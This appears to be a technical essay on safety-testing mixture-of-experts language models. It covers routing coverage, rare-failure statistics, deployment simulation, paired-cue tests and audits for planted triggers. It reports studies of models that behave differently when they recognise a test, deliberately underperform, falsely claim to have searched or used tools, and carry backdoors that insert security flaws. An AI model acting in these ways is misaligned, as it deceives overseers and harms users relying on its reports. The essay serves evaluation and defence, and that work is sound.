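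InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the other two bugs. A wrong setting on one type of hardware corrupted the output of several models for days. A compiler error disrupted the choice of the next token in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. That choice also uses a "top-k" step, but it selects among possible words rather than experts. Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms, so a fault could affect a request on one platform but not the same request on another.

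Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. In the passage Willison quotes, the company says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step might not change the final score. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. Anthropic responded by promising to run more sensitive evaluations in more places.

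A similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026, this time in the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes in that software. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. Another was an instruction to write shorter answers, which passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, so no test through it could have found either problem. A test of the tool itself would have found the bug only if it resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour.

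Anthropic's accounts of both episodes concern the quality of answers, not refusals or honesty. A fault that weakened safeguards could be even harder to notice, since users are more likely to complain about bad code than about the model complying with a harmful request.

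## How much of the switching a test suite can cover

*Coverage* is the share of a system's inputs, modules or paths that a test suite has exercised, so it depends heavily on which of these the evaluator counts. For example, a thousand prompts can exercise every expert in a mixture-of-experts model but almost none of the possible combinations of experts.

### From single experts to full selections

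OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, and the router in each layer picks 8 of that layer's experts for every token. An evaluator could aim to cover each of the 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts. If some failures might occur only when two experts run together, the evaluator would have to cover pairs. There are 120 ways to choose two layers and 64 × 64 ways to choose one expert from each, which makes 491,520 cross-layer pairs. A full selection specifies all eight experts in every layer. One layer allows about 4.4 billion sets of eight, so 16 layers allow about 10¹⁵⁴ full selections for a single token.

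Pairs are easier to cover than their number suggests, because each token exercises 120 × 8 × 8 = 7,680 of them at once. For a rough sense of scale, suppose that the routers used all experts evenly and that each layer chose independently of the others. If there are N items to cover and a token exercises any given one with probability p, the expected number still uncovered after n tokens is

$$N(1-p)^n$$

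which drops below one after roughly (ln N)/p tokens.

| Items to cover | Number in OLMoE | Chance that a token exercises a given one | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single experts | 1,024 | 1 in 8 | 50 |
| Pairs from two layers | 491,520 | 1 in 64 | 830 |
| Triples from three layers | 147 million | 1 in 512 | 9,600 |
| One expert from every layer | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Full selections | 10¹⁵⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ | 10¹⁵⁷ |

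On these assumptions, a page or two of text would cover every pair, but no test suite could cover the last two rows. Larger models need more text. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) lists 40 layers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each with 256 experts, 8 of them active. The model therefore has 51 million cross-layer pairs, which would take about 18,000 tokens to cover, and about 10⁵⁸⁴ possible full selections.

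Real routers spread probability much less evenly across experts. *MoE-Spec* (2026) measured OLMoE's routing over groups of 63 candidate tokens. In code generation, 8 of the 64 experts received over 90% of the routers' probability, while in summarisation it took 24 experts to reach 90%. More varied prompts reach far more experts. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that the text normally used to calibrate compression reaches only some of the experts, but prompts from many domains reached nearly all of them.

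### How many paths matter

Most of the possible combinations may never occur, since the choices in different layers are linked. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple, 2026) examines which ones do, recording only the top-ranked expert in each layer for simplicity. The smaller model in the paper has 24 layers of 16 experts, which allows 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, paths. Large training runs use around 10¹³ tokens, so even if every token took a new path, training would cover only about one path in 10¹⁶. The model runs four experts per layer, and counting all four would raise the number of possible selections to about 10⁷⁸.

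Gu and colleagues ran 7.18 million tokens through the model and calculated its *routing entropy*, which measures how widely tokens spread over paths:

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\,\log_2 P(e)$$

P(e) is the share of tokens that took path e. If tokens were spread evenly over K paths, the entropy H would be log₂K bits. The model's entropy was 22.20 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 4.8 million paths. Gu and colleagues conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths.

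However, a sample of this size could hardly have given a much higher figure. The maximum possible entropy was log₂(7,180,000), or 22.8 bits, which would have required all 7.18 million tokens to take different paths. Even a model that spread its tokens evenly over a trillion paths would have scored about 22.8. The measured 22.20 is so close to this ceiling that it may reflect the sample size more than the model's behaviour, so the 4.8 million is best treated as a lower bound.

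Some of the concentration is real, though. The sample contained 6,263,708 distinct paths, so over 900,000 tokens took a path that another token had already taken. If the model had used all 10²⁹ paths evenly, even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely. Some paths also have recognisable roles, such as handling punctuation, people's names or verbs like "said" and "explained". The model apparently has a set of common paths, which a test suite can cover, and an enormous number of rare ones.

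Gu and colleagues also tested how many paths a model needs, using their own design, PathMoE, in which neighbouring layers share a router. After 1.25% of the training, they identified the most common paths and restricted the rest of the training to the top 10, 100 or 500. The table shows average accuracy on eight tasks and two of the individual results.

| Paths allowed | Average of eight tasks | Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | Physical reasoning (PIQA) |
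|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 48.2% | 47.0% | 67.5% |
| 500 | 48.9% | 48.2% | 66.0% |
| All | 48.7% | 47.8% | 66.8% |

The model with 500 paths did as well as the unrestricted one. This is encouraging, because a developer could build such a model and test every path. But it doesn't show that the rare paths in an ordinary model are unimportant, since the restricted model learned to work without them during training. The tasks could also easily miss damage to a less common ability, since accuracy on physical reasoning was the same with 10 paths as with all of them. None of the tasks measured refusals or honesty.

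Another of their experiments suggests that paths in an ordinary model are far from interchangeable. When Gu and colleagues randomly reassigned the experts in every layer, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose more than fiftyfold in the ordinary model and about threefold in PathMoE. Random reassignment is much harsher than a rare path chosen by the router, so rare paths probably have a much smaller effect in normal use.

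### What random sampling can find

An evaluator who can't cover everything can still sample. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) sets out, if each of K types is equally likely, the chance that a given type is still unseen after n independent draws is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/K}$$

The same formula applies to any event that occurs once in K inputs on average. For a 1-in-100,000 event, reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 100,000 × ln 20, or about 300,000, independent tests. A suite of 1,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of including it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a 1-in-100,000 failure would happen about 10,000 times a day.

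The tests also have to be independent. If the failure depends on the kind of request, 300,000 prompts made by changing the names and numbers in 300 templates may be little more informative than 300 tests.

Evaluators usually don't know how common the paths they have missed are. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new type:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

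Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types, such as paths, that occurred exactly once. The estimate works because an observation's path is absent from the rest of the sample only if that path occurred once, so f₁/n is the share of observations that would have been new given all the others. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n. For 1,000 independent observations, that is a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

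Gu and colleagues don't report f₁, the number of paths that occurred once, but their totals give a minimum. Every other path accounts for at least two tokens, so f₁ must be at least 2 × 6,263,708 − 7,180,000, or about 5.3 million. This means at least 74% of the tokens took a path that no other token took. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next token would also have at least a 74% chance of taking a new path. The same calculation gives at least 42% for PathMoE. These figures are approximate because tokens in running text aren't independent, but an evaluator who tested the ordinary model on 7 million tokens would still not have tested the exact paths that most future tokens would take.

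Software testers get much smaller figures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a tester looking for new program behaviour to an ecologist looking for new species. Its main example is a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates huge numbers of inputs, running on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. A week of testing found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

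An image library has less varied behaviour than a language model, but the fuzzer's way of counting also lowers the unseen share. It groups paths that run through the same parts of the program about equally often, then counts the groups. An evaluator of an MoE model could group expert paths in the same way to reduce the unseen share, although a group might then include paths that behave differently.

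*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing idea to machine learning in deployment. It estimates the share of use that falls in conditions with too few tests to support a judgement, including those with none. This is closer to what evaluators need than the share in untested conditions alone, because one successful run on a path is very weak evidence that the path is safe.

### Triggers outside the test distribution

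Böhme points out that his estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. This limit is more serious for language models. If a trigger has zero probability under the test distribution, no number of tests will find it. For example, three Latin words make Gaperon switch to French, and a billion prompts without those words won't reveal the trigger. The Good-Turing estimate could still fall almost to zero, because it measures only the unseen share of the *test* distribution.

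Evaluation awareness can have the same effect. If a model misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, the misbehaviour will never appear in a suite whose prompts all look like tests. Sampling from real conversations can reduce this risk, but it won't find a trigger that first appears after release.

As long as a test suite has some chance of sampling the situations that cause a failure, an evaluator can find the failure by running more tests. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 real conversations, but the suite samples the relevant situations at a tenth of their real rate. The evaluator then needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, instead of about 30,000.

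Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast rare failures from fewer tests. They estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful response, rather than recording whether a single response is harmful. This probability may be small but measurable even for a query that the model usually refuses. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set to the highest probability among the much larger number of queries in a deployment. When they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

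The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the most dangerous queries follow the pattern of the somewhat less dangerous ones. Module switching could break the second assumption. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 takes an expert path that always produces a harmful answer. A set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. The ten highest probabilities would all come from other paths, so extrapolating from them would not predict the harmful answers.

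### Coverage criteria borrowed from software

Programmers have long used *structural coverage criteria*, which measure how much of a program's structure the tests exercise. One of these, branch coverage, requires every decision in the program to go each way at least once. Tests can meet this requirement and still miss a bug. Suppose a program sets x to zero if condition A holds, and later divides by x if condition B holds. One test with only A true and another with only B true would achieve full branch coverage, but the program crashes only when both are true.

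*Combinatorial testing* closes this gap by requiring tests to cover every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, and so on. For settings A and B, it requires all four combinations, including the one that crashes. Covering pairs of experts applies the same idea to an MoE model.

We learn almost nothing about a neural network from ordinary code coverage, because every input runs nearly the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input could execute all of a network's code while activating under 10% of its neurons. The paper proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Its analogy is a program with a bug that appears only when the input is 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug, so random testing would almost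 certainly miss it.

DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and also make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including a driving network that steered correctly in one scene but turned into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. The search for disagreement may have contributed more to finding these errors than neuron coverage did. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) similarly attributes the errors found in this line of work to searches aimed at fooling the network. Neuron coverage can also be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100% and that failures remain beyond that point.

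The most thorough early criticism of neuron coverage came from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 test suites for eight image and driving networks, using attacks that look for small image changes that cause errors. They modified the attacks to activate more neurons and checked whether suites with higher coverage found more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

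The method may partly explain the negative result, because an attack that also has to activate more neurons has less freedom to find errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. Their results are still a good reason not to make it the main goal when generating tests.

### Coverage measures for language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and added one of two sets of altered copies. The alterations in the first set were harmless, such as "Htow" for "How", while similar alterations in the second made the model answer wrongly. A measure that detects errors should rise more with the second set.

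On average, the inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. For example, one measure counts neurons whose activity goes outside the range seen in training. In GPT-type models, it rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless copies and by 22.1 with the inputs that caused errors. Simple neuron coverage could not rise in some cases, because BERT had already reached 100% at the lowest threshold. Most of the measures rose when a suite became more varied, so they can help an evaluator notice that a suite is too narrow.

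*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found significant differences in neuron coverage between normal and jailbreak queries. The two results are compatible because Ren and colleagues compared alterations of the same kind, whereas jailbreaks often differ from normal queries in length, style and subject. Any of these differences could change which neurons are active.

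Ren and colleagues left out combinatorial and path measures because they require too much computation on a large model's neurons. An MoE model has far fewer experts than neurons, so this objection doesn't apply to pairs of experts. A table of 491,520 pairs would fit easily on a laptop. No one seems to have published a test of whether suites that cover more expert pairs find more failures, and the record of neuron coverage is a reason not to assume they do.

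In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how well a test suite covers safety-related concepts, rather than trying to cover every neuron. They collect a model's internal states on a small set of harmful prompts and find the main directions along which these states vary. As with the evaluation-awareness probe, a new prompt's score for each direction is how far its internal state points that way, but here it is measured relative to the average for the original prompts. Six measures use these scores to assess how well a suite covers the concepts individually and in combination. Wei and colleagues report that coverage rises when they add effective jailbreaks, but not when they add harmless prompts or rewordings of prompts already in the suite. Neuron-based measures did not make this distinction.

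This is a more useful target than neurons in general, but the result depends on the prompts used to find the directions. If they contain nothing about financial fraud, for example, a suite could score well without testing that subject properly. The measure also doesn't record which experts ran, so an evaluator of an MoE model could combine it with a routing log to check whether harmful requests on each subject reached the experts that normally handle it.

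### Whether to cover every expert

Running every expert at least once is a sensible minimum for a general-purpose test suite, but it doesn't establish safety. An expert that behaves well on code may behave differently on medical questions, partly because it uses different neurons for them. Zhou and colleagues found that a minority of experts hold most of the neurons that matter for any one subject, while many hold few or none. An expert could therefore appear in the log for a medical question even though it contributed almost nothing to the answer.

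A model's behaviour also depends on how its experts are combined. SafeMoE's experts were unsafe individually but mostly safe together, and the planted trigger in OLMoE left every expert unchanged. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took two models that nobody had tampered with, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, and retrained only the final layer's router. This changed how often the models solved competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. A test of the experts alone would have shown no difference. They also point out that the main training objective scores only the route a token takes. Training therefore provides little direct evidence about how well the model would do on other routes, which a small change in context or rounding might select.

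A theoretical result raises a similar concern about inputs on which an expert has not run. In *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) study how accurately each expert's behaviour can be estimated from a system's combined output. In their simplified model, the guarantees for sparse routing cover each expert only where it is active. Leaving out some of these regions adds an error term controlled by the square root of their total probability, so omitting regions that contain 1% of inputs could add a term on the scale of 10%. The result concerns statistical estimation rather than safety testing, but it shows that a rarely used region can matter out of proportion to its probability.

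However, covering every expert isn't always necessary. Some experts are nearly redundant, and others may hardly affect the behaviour being tested. *QuantaSpike* (2026) used sample text to decide how to round each expert's weights when compressing a model. More varied text reached many more experts but left the compressed model's perplexity unchanged. The experiment was small, and perplexity can easily miss damage to rare abilities, so this shows only that extra coverage doesn't always bring a measurable benefit.

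An expert may also be so rare in deployment that it can't affect the overall failure rate much. If an untested expert takes part in 0.01% of responses, it can directly cause failures in at most 0.01% of all responses. The evaluator has to count responses rather than tokens, because an expert that runs on only 1 token in 10,000 would take part in about 5% of 500-token responses if its uses were scattered at random. The limit also assumes that users don't seek the expert out. An attacker who finds a prompt that reaches it can send that prompt repeatedly, which raises the share of responses the expert takes part in.

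Grouping similar paths gives the evaluator fewer things to test, but each group needs enough tests to measure its failure rate. If a group passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system fails on less than 0.1% of that group's inputs. For 100 groups, that comes to 300,000 tests. Using ten groups would cut the number to 30,000, but a rare and dangerous path would be more likely to share a group with common, harmless ones, and the tests in that group might never reach it.

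## Tests suited to systems that switch modules

Evaluators can learn more by matching their tests to the possible causes of a gap between evaluation and deployment behaviour than by adding more prompts of the same kind. The extra prompts mostly exercise routes and situations that the test suite already covers.

| Possible cause of a gap | Suitable test | What the evaluator still won't know |
|---|---|---|
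| Deployment uses the modules in different proportions (usage shift) | Compare routing signatures from the tests and from real traffic, then add tests on the under-used routes | Whether the same modules compute something different on real inputs |
| A module fails more often on real inputs (within-module shift) | Simulate deployment with real conversations | How often very rare failures happen, or failures in situations with no precedent |
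| The model recognises tests | Use paired prompts that differ only in signs of a test; steer the model's internal state | Whether the model reacts to signs that nobody varied |
| A planted or rare switch | Suppress or force modules and look for changed behaviour | Whether any real input would cause the same switch |
| Serving conditions | Test the deployed system and monitor it after release | How the system will behave after its next update |

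### Comparing the routes

An evaluator can look for usage shift by comparing the routing signature of the test suite with that of a sample of deployment traffic. A new model has no traffic before release, but its developer can run it on conversations from the previous model.

Any two samples of text will differ a little, so the comparison needs a baseline. When measuring changes in a model's behaviour, Kaplan uses a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and treats any difference as noise. For routing, the evaluator could first compare two random halves of the real conversations. If the halves differ by 0.02 on a drift score and the test suite differs from real traffic by 0.15, chance explains little of the gap.

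It also helps to count experts separately for each stage of a response. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) does this for the instructions, the user's text, the reasoning and the answer when measuring how much routing changes with the prompt. When the instructions were automatically rewritten, routing changed by about the same amount at every depth in a Qwen model, but the change roughly doubled from the first quarter of gpt-oss to the last, a difference that a single total for the whole model would hide.

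Next, the evaluator tests the neglected paths. Suppose one group of similar paths handles 8% of real requests but only 5 of the 1,000 tests in a suite. Adding 295 real requests that take those paths gives 300 tests, and if all of them pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the group fails less than about 1% of the time. Sorting paths by how common they are and plotting the share of tokens they cover, as Gu and colleagues do, may help the evaluator choose the groups. The evaluator can test the most common paths separately but has to group the many rare ones.

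The extra tests distort the estimate of the overall failure rate unless the evaluator weights each group by its share of deployment. If the neglected group makes up 8% of deployment and fails 2% of the time, and everything else fails 0.1% of the time, the system's failure rate is 0.08 × 2% + 0.92 × 0.1%, or about 0.25%. Pooling the 1,295 tests without weights would give about 0.54%.

A router tends to spread its weight more evenly over the experts when an input is unlike its training data, so an evaluator could use this spread to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) tested this on a system of adapters and reported an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.67 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where guessing gives 0.5. An evaluator who relied on this signal would miss many of them.

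Routing records are more informative about harmful requests. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited four open MoE models without reading any prompts or answers. It counted the processor threads each expert used while the model read a prompt, a number that rises in proportion to the tokens the expert receives. A linear detector then scored each request using each expert's share of the work and how concentrated the work was in each layer. On harmful requests from a dataset not used in its training, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.918 for every model and processor.

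The harmless requests in this experiment were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced. This controls for sentence structure but not for vocabulary, so the detector may partly be recognising dangerous words. The detector's AUROC was above 0.95 on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, but that test compared disguised harmful requests with plain harmless ones, and the disguise could have changed the routing.

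RouteScan also covers only the prompt, so it can flag a risky request but can't detect whether the model complied. An auditor could use the same thread counts to compare test traffic with deployment traffic, although Lv and colleagues did not try this.

### Simulating deployment

An evaluator can estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use by testing it on such use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, does this in five steps.

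1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Remove identifying information and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
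5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, if 40 out of 200,000 simulated responses lie about having used a tool, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 30 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers finalised the main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

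The first test was whether deployment simulation predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. It was compared with a set of difficult prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were about extremism, where they produced no failures before or after and so predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the gap was smaller, with deployment simulation right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the 27-case comparison is the better guide to how often a forecast will be right.

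The forecast rates also correlated with the real rates, at 0.91 across 60 combinations of model and category. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 the same as a doubling from 100 to 200. A high correlation mostly means that the method can tell common problems from rare ones, since the correlation would be perfect even if every forecast were ten times too low.

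The assumption that nothing would change was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat it in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

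The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Because the model and the openings were the same, any remaining difference from its real failure rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the large errors, and the researchers suspect the main problem was a mismatch between the simulation's software and the product's. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.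 This is encouraging for an MoE model, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and their style could have affected the new model's routing. The result suggests that such effects were modest, although the researchers did not record routing.

GPT-5.2 also treated the simulated conversations much like real ones, labelling about 5% of each as tests when asked. It reasoned about grading or oversight in 0.076% of simulated conversations and 0.12% of real ones, compared with 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of alignment tests.

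The main advantage of using real openings to test a system that switches modules is that nobody has to identify the modules. The router selects experts in roughly the same proportions as in deployment, and those experts receive realistic inputs, so one forecast covers both usage shift and within-module shift. Because the forecast combines the two, a bad forecast can't be used to tell which one occurred.

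Tool use is harder to simulate because the results depend on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tool results. In coding tasks, a model asked to tell a real record from a simulated one at first mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

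### Simulating deployment with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

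The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and their correlation with real rates was 0.65. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a problem affects 1 or 3 responses in 10,000. In the paper on deployment simulation, which covers fewer models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

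With the public data, errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agentic work, such as lying about tools, than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the data contain little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents now do. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside evaluator would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error roughly tripled for detecting concealed uncertainty.

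### Paired prompts and steering

Testing a model on real conversations reduces the signs of a test, but it doesn't show how the model would react to those signs. A *paired-cue test* measures that reaction by giving the model each request twice, once with such a sign and once without, and keeping everything else the same.

Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, each with and without the sign. It refuses 150 in both versions, answers 20 in both, refuses 24 only when the sign is present, and refuses 6 only when it is absent. The refusal rate is therefore 78% without the sign and 87% with it. The 170 requests with matching results don't show the direction of the effect, so the McNemar test uses only the other 30. If the sign had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about 0.14% of the time.

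*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used a careful version of this design on four dense models in six languages. Every request began with the same sentence, followed by nothing or by one of four notes. Announcing a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average. Two other notes, which both said that responses were logged, provide a more useful comparison for test design. One gave product improvement as the purpose, and the other said that a safety team would review responses for compliance with usage policies. Refusals were 4.6 points higher with the second note, which never mentioned a test. But that note also reminded the model of the usage policies, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to evaluation awareness.

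An announcement is also an unusually obvious sign. In a realistic test, a model has to infer its situation from the task and the environment, which evaluators can also vary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own staff working with a coding agent to separate the effects of the task from those of the environment. If a model suspects a test even when its task is real, something in the environment is probably causing the suspicion.

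Evaluators can then remove the signs they find. Anthropic reports that models recognised tests less often when it rewrote implausible scenarios, and also when it used a classifier to keep its automated audits realistic. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents must notice when a different group of tools becomes the reliable one. Automated checks scan every prompt and tool description for words that would give away the right group. The models hardly ever mentioned being tested, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never did in 35,095 pieces of reasoning.

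However, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

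Steering can test whether a model is aware of being evaluated even when it doesn't say so. The evaluator reruns the same prompts while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested, and uses a random steering direction of the same strength as a control. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* shows that steering can work in a model trained to behave differently under evaluation.

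The right signal is hard to find. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They used the symbol as a label for each response and tested whether three families of methods for reading a model's internal state could recover it. None did so reliably. The label is imperfect, since the model added the symbol for nearly all the questions in a standard knowledge test but for only 5% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Still, the failure means that an evaluator who steers a model and sees no change can't conclude that awareness had no effect, since the steering may have missed the signal.

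Steering can also mix up the different beliefs about a test that *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes. If it suppresses them all at once, two real effects could cancel out. Looking at how individual responses change, as in the McNemar test, is therefore safer than looking at the average alone.

### Suppressing and forcing modules

Paired prompts can only reveal reactions to signs the evaluator thought of. An evaluator with access to an open MoE model can instead change the modules directly and check whether its behaviour changes, without knowing what input would cause the switch.

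An evaluator can suppress an expert before or after the router chooses. Removing the expert beforehand makes the router choose another in its place, which imitates a shift in usage. Deleting the output after the router has chosen that expert measures what the expert contributes. Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen experts, as the experiments on refusal showed.

*TEXAS* (2026) gives a reasonable way to choose candidate experts. It compares how often each expert runs when the model succeeds and when it fails, and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, an evaluator who compared 1,024 experts at the usual 5% threshold would expect about 51 to pass by chance.

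An evaluator can also force a different choice of experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) replaced each token's experts with ones that the router had ranked in the middle, then measured how much worse the model predicted text. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the input and weights fixed and added increasing noise to the router's scores. The model's usual next token fell steadily in rank as the noise grew. Counting refusals or false claims at each noise level would turn this into a safety test. A model that stops refusing after a little noise deserves more attention than one that keeps refusing until its text becomes incoherent.

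Using middle-ranked experts or adding heavy noise is a harsher test than most changes a model will meet in use. Yoon and colleagues use a milder test, comparing the router's choice with sampled alternatives for the same token. The most realistic test forces routes recorded in deployment onto the test prompts, as Liang and colleagues did when they imposed a model's original routing after safety training.

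Forcing experts to run may be more useful than suppressing them for finding a planted switch. Suppressing an expert can't remove a behaviour that the trigger hasn't yet produced, but forcing it might produce the behaviour without the trigger. For a model the size of OLMoE, forcing each of the 1,024 experts in turn on 100 prompts would take 102,400 responses, which is feasible. Forcing every pair of experts from different layers would take about 49 million responses, so a switch that needs two experts together could easily go undetected. The method might also fail if the behaviour depends on information in the trigger that the expert never receives on ordinary prompts.

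False alarms are the other problem, because forcing experts that the router would never have chosen can make any model behave oddly. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) shows why an audit needs a clean model for comparison. The researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents, then gave an automated auditor 36 of its outputs. In all 10 runs, the auditor concluded that the model had a hidden policy, but it concluded the same about a clean model in 9 out of 10. Only the auditor's description of the trigger distinguished the two models. The auditor could identify the trigger because the sample included work both with and without other agents.

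A clean model can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal activity of a suspect model and a clean reference on ordinary text, looking for unexplained differences. It needs no trigger or description of the bad behaviour. Developers may have an earlier version they trust, but outsiders often won't. Access matters in general. *AuditBench* (2026) cites one exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

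Developers could also make switching easier to audit from the start. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) proposes a design that records how much each earlier layer contributed to a routing decision. The design checks this record against the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out. After a bad response, the record could help explain why a particular expert ran.

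### Testing what people use

None of these tests predicts deployment behaviour well if the evaluator runs them on a different system than the deployed one. The errors in OpenAI's forecasts suggest that differences in the serving software can matter more than differences in the conversations. Evaluators should therefore run the tests with the product's own router, safety filters, hardware and compression format, and run some of them at busy times, when requests share batches.

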